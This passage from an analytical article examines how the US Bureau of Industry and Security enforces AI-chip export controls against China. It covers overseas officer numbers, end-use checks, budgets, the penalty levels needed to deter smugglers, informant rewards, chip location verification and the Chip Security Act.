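A company that rents out chips can usually count them, but it may not know who is using them. Apex was openly an Alibaba subsidiary, but another customer could hide its identity by renting through a company in a third country, as smugglers do when they buy chips. The provider would then have to trace that company's owners. The rule requires this due diligence, but the provider earns more if it finds no problem.

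Checking what the chips are used for is even harder. Electricity and network records can show that a cluster is running at full power around the clock, as it would during a large training run, but they can't easily show whether it is training a chatbot or a large recommender system. Tenants also have legitimate reasons to keep their data and software private. An inspector visiting a data center would see the same servers in either case, and BIS has few inspectors.

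The February deadline may at least produce better data. If companies that rent out chips apply for licenses, BIS will learn how much compute they have been supplying to Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk could only estimate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has already published the applications to sell H200s to China, and could publish these too.

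## The officers who enforce the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on a small number of agents, called export control officers, at American embassies and consulates to find out whether controlled goods are where the exporter said they would be. In July 2026 the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page listed eleven positions, plus an analyst in Canada. The officers cover everything BIS controls, from firearms to AI chips.

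### Where the eleven positions are

| Post | Officers | Countries listed under the post |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU member states, Switzerland |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
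| Helsinki and Taipei | 1 each | None given |

The country lists are meant to help exporters find the right office, so they are only a rough guide to which officer inspects where. Taiwan, for example, is still listed under Hong Kong, although Taipei has its own officer.

People often complain that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia. The website supports this, listing only one post in the region, in Singapore, with one officer who also handles Australia. It doesn't list Thailand, Vietnam or Indonesia under any post, so either the same officer covers them or nobody does.

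The claim may now be out of date. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas in fiscal 2026 and wanted 65 the following year (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). In June 2025 he had put the number at 12 and hoped to reach 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). He didn't say where the 25 were. The website may be old, or the 25 may include funded positions that BIS hasn't filled.

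### Agents, analysts and the budget

Most enforcement staff work in the United States, where special agents investigate cases and analysts look for suspicious exports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the increase, however, went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains.

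| Part of BIS | Positions, fiscal 2013 | Positions, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Licensing and rule-writing | 217 | 218 |
| Technology supply chain office | 0 | 104 |
| Management (the remainder) | 15 | 16 |

The number of funded positions can overstate how many people are at work. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant, leaving about 533 people. By July 2026 BIS had 299 enforcement positions, according to Kessler, but he didn't say how many were filled. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm alert, describes "significant personnel turnover" over the previous year and a half.

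GAO also found that BIS had no current long-term staffing plan. The agency last made one in 2016, and its budget requests stopped mentioning it after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked for the model behind a newer staffing estimate, BIS didn't provide it. Outsiders can't check how the agency arrived at a particular number, though it may well be right that it needs more agents.

BIS's budget has grown more slowly than the agency wanted. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025, but in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of that, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. In May the administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026 (sometimes misreported as $313 million). House appropriators proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025)), and Senate appropriators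 proposed much less (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025)). The final amount was $235 million, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary.

| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2026 | Administration's request | $303 million |
| 2026 | House committee's bill | $303 million |
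| 2026 | Senate committee's bill | $211 million |
| 2026 | Enacted in January 2026 | $235 million |
| 2027 | Administration's request | $450 million |

BIS got about 40% of the increase it had asked for. For 2027 it requested 1,077 positions in all, including 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler said the enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. He told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle.

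### How an end-use check works

Officers make two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, they try to establish whether the buyer is a genuine business before BIS decides on the application. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. If a buyer turns out to be unreliable, BIS can put it on a trade blacklist or open an investigation.

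The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them. Divided among eleven officers, that is

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 11 ≈ 147 checks per officer per year

or about three a week. The figure for the previous year was at least 127, based on the more than 1,400 checks cited in an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). If some positions were vacant, the officers actually in post did more.

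An officer who makes three visits a week while also traveling between countries, advising companies and working with foreign governments has little time to test servers or trace a buyer's owners.

These checks cover all kinds of goods. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and roughly a fifth of new AI compute is going outside the United States. That suggests up to 1.3 million exported Nvidia chips, or about 160,000 servers with eight chips each. Even if officers checked only these servers, there would be about 100 for every visit. But one visit to a data center can cover thousands of servers, so the task is easier than that ratio suggests and depends more on the number of buyers than on the number of chips.

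Timing is a bigger weakness, because an officer who checks after delivery can at best discover that the chips are gone. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before BIS had decided on a license. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so that is roughly one check for every 565 applications. A visit to New Matrix's address in Beijing, for example, could have revealed the apparently empty office before BIS cleared the company to receive H200s.

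The new licensing requirements for data centers and for countries such as Malaysia give BIS more chances to check buyers before chips ship, but they also create more work in the region where BIS had one officer.

### How large a penalty would deter smugglers

BIS can't inspect every buyer, so it also has to make smuggling a bad bet. Take the $103 million delivery of more than 2,000 chips that The New York Times reported in 2024. If the seller had bought 2,000 chips at $25,000 each, they would have cost $50 million, for a profit of $53 million. A smuggler who cares only about the average result will go ahead if

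profit > chance of detection × penalty

With a 25% chance of detection, the rate Epoch AI borrowed from tax evasion, the penalty has to exceed $212 million to deter smuggling that earns a $53 million profit ($53 million ÷ 0.25). A penalty equal to the profit would not be enough, because the smuggler would avoid paying it three times out of four.

In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, puts the maximum administrative fine for an export violation at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is larger. The limit is $206 million, just short of the required amount, if BIS values the deal at the resale price, but only $100 million if it uses the purchase price.

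But $103 million was a high price, more than $51,000 per chip. The Wall Street Journal found sellers offering eight-chip servers for $300,000, or $37,500 per chip. At that price the 2,000 chips would sell for $75 million, for a profit of $25 million, and the maximum fine would be enough.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the chips sell for $103 million | Penalty needed if they sell for $75 million |
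|---|---|---|
| 10% | $530 million | $250 million |
| 25% | $212 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $106 million | $50 million |
| 80% | $66 million | $31 million |
| Maximum fine (twice the resale price) | $206 million | $150 million |

The calculation leaves out prison, which many smugglers probably fear more than a fine, and the government's power to seize their profits. It also assumes that every detected smuggler pays. A shell company in Malaysia may have no money left when investigators arrive, and its owner may live in China. If only half of detected smugglers pay, the penalty in the first example has to double to $424 million.

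Peters argued that the maximum penalty is too low and compared it with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the arms export law allows. That comparison doesn't mean much for AI chips. The maximum is $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so the $374,000 figure applies only to deals worth less than $187,000. A single eight-chip server usually costs more than that. For a $600,000 deal, which buys two or three servers, the maximum is $1.2 million.

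Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% deters a smuggler as much as doubling the fine. It also gives officials a better chance of stopping the chips before they reach China, which a fine after the fact can't do.

### Actual fines and sentences

Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS, and the agency has imposed even larger fines since. Most of the money comes from a few big companies:

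| Company | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Sold chip design tools to blacklisted Chinese companies |
| Bosch | $36 million | Electronics and car software reached a blacklisted company |
| Exyte Management | $1.5 million | Failed to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies |

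None of the four cases involves smuggled AI chips. The Applied Materials fine was the legal maximum, which implies that the illegal sales were worth about $126 million. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025, with fines totaling $108 million. Cadence paid $95 million of that, and the other 52 fines averaged about $250,000, roughly the price of one server.

BIS investigations that year led to 65 criminal convictions and 2,668 months in prison, an average of 41 months per conviction. The average for individuals is higher because some of those convicted were companies. But these sentences are weak evidence about chip smuggling, since the cases include guns sent to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela. One defendant received 192 months in a case that combined aircraft exports with cocaine trafficking.

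The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The broker who pleaded guilty won't be sentenced until September 2027, so someone deciding today whether to smuggle chips doesn't yet know how severely those involved in the largest case will be punished.

Officials argue that more agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters said BIS enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument to appropriators, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But the next 290 agents could bring in less money per agent if the existing agents have already taken the easiest cases. Judging enforcement by the money it brings in also favors cases against rich companies over cases against smugglers who can't pay, although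 the smugglers may have moved more chips.

### What more officers could do to the delay

At 147 checks each per year, 20 officers could make about 2,900 checks, 25 could make 3,700 and 65 could make 9,600. How much that would slow Chinese AI depends on which buyers they check. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so a few checks on the right buyers would matter more than thousands elsewhere.

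If BIS visited the 50 largest chip buyers in Southeast Asia every three months, it would make 200 visits a year, which two officers could manage if they did little else. Frequent visits would matter because smugglers can move chips quickly. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

But officials did visit both of the largest buyers. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers to stage one visit. The other visit was to Megaspeed, which BIS did not blacklist until 17 months later. More officers would not have helped much if the visits were easy to stage or nobody acted on the results.

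GAO also found that BIS keeps its reports about foreign buyers' reliability on a classified website that few people at the Defense and Energy departments can open, a problem that hiring alone won't solve. Energy officials, who help review license applications, told GAO they didn't always know whether a report existed. Commerce agreed to give the other agencies better access.

The delay formula gives an idea of what better enforcement could achieve. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Suppose the same amount arrived in 2026, the 660,000 smuggled earlier were still running, and the rest of China's compute grew to 3 million H100-equivalents. China would then have 4.14 million. Halving the year's smuggling would leave 3.9 million, and

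12 × ln(4.14 ÷ 3.9) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.4 months

So a very successful year of enforcement would add about two weeks to the delay, and stopping all smuggling for the year would add about four. If China's compute were growing only 2.5-fold a year, the figures would be about three and a half and seven weeks. The effect would build up if enforcement stayed strong for several years.

The figures also depend on the assumption that smugglers don't adapt. If officers watched the biggest buyers closely, smugglers could split their orders among many shell companies. BIS would find the smaller orders harder to catch, but they would cost more to arrange and the chips would be harder to combine into a training cluster.

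### The bill for at least 20 officers

In July 2025 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill that would require BIS to station at least 20 export control officers abroad, up from 11, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 41 to 3 on April 22, 2026, according to LegiList's *Export Controls Enforcement Act*. That was the latest action listed as of June.

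If BIS does have 25 officials abroad, it already exceeds the bill's minimum. The law would still protect against later cuts, but it wouldn't add officers unless Congress raised the minimum. The 2027 budget request would make a much bigger difference.

### Rewards for informants

An informant can reveal a scheme before an officer has any reason to visit. Large smuggling operations need brokers, warehouse workers, truckers and accountants, and any of them might report the scheme for enough money. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025)).

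Rewards for informants are a good way to deter smuggling because they raise the chance of detection and make it riskier for smugglers to hire help. But if the rewards come out of fines, an informant could get rich by exposing an American server maker and might get nothing for exposing a shell company with no assets. BIS would need a separate fund to attract informants who know about shell companies.

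People also need to feel safe reporting export violations. A year after the Senate committee's vote, Representative Julie Johnson was still questioning Kessler about the lack of protection for those who do, according to her office's *Johnson in Committee* (2026).

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. One option is for a computer at a known location to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore.

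A fast reply is good evidence that the chip hasn't left the region, provided nobody has copied the secret code that identifies it. A slow reply is weaker evidence of smuggling, because ordinary network traffic can also delay a message.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Since Nvidia already sells software that it says helps locate its chips, Foster's account is easier to believe than the claim that tracking can't be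 done at all.

But the bill might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, argues that inspections need to be random or come at very short notice. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support her argument. She also objects to the deadlines, which give Commerce up to a year to impose the first requirement. Chips already in China by then would be unaffected.

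The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text of the annual defense bill, released on December 8, includes the act and two other export bills. Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9, before final votes in both chambers.

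### Making sellers responsible

Sellers have more staff than BIS, know their customers better and can refuse to ship. They also have money, so fines are more likely to deter them than to deter a shell company. If a server maker knowingly sold $510 million of servers for diversion to China, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion.

The Exyte case shows that BIS can already punish a company for failing to prevent transfers to blacklisted firms. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring sellers to find out who will use the computing power. Nvidia has also announced larger compliance programs. By early December, neither the rule nor Nvidia's programs had been in place for a month.

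A seller loses business by asking hard questions. Higher fines would give it more reason to ask them, and Congress is considering bills that could raise the maximum fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). Peters has also supported giving the government ten years to bring a case instead of five, which would help with smuggling networks that take years to investigate (Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*).

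Fines work best when companies know what the rules require, but CSIS found that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose. BIS would also need its own officers to check what sellers report, because sellers' employees were allegedly involved in both the New York and Taiwan cases.
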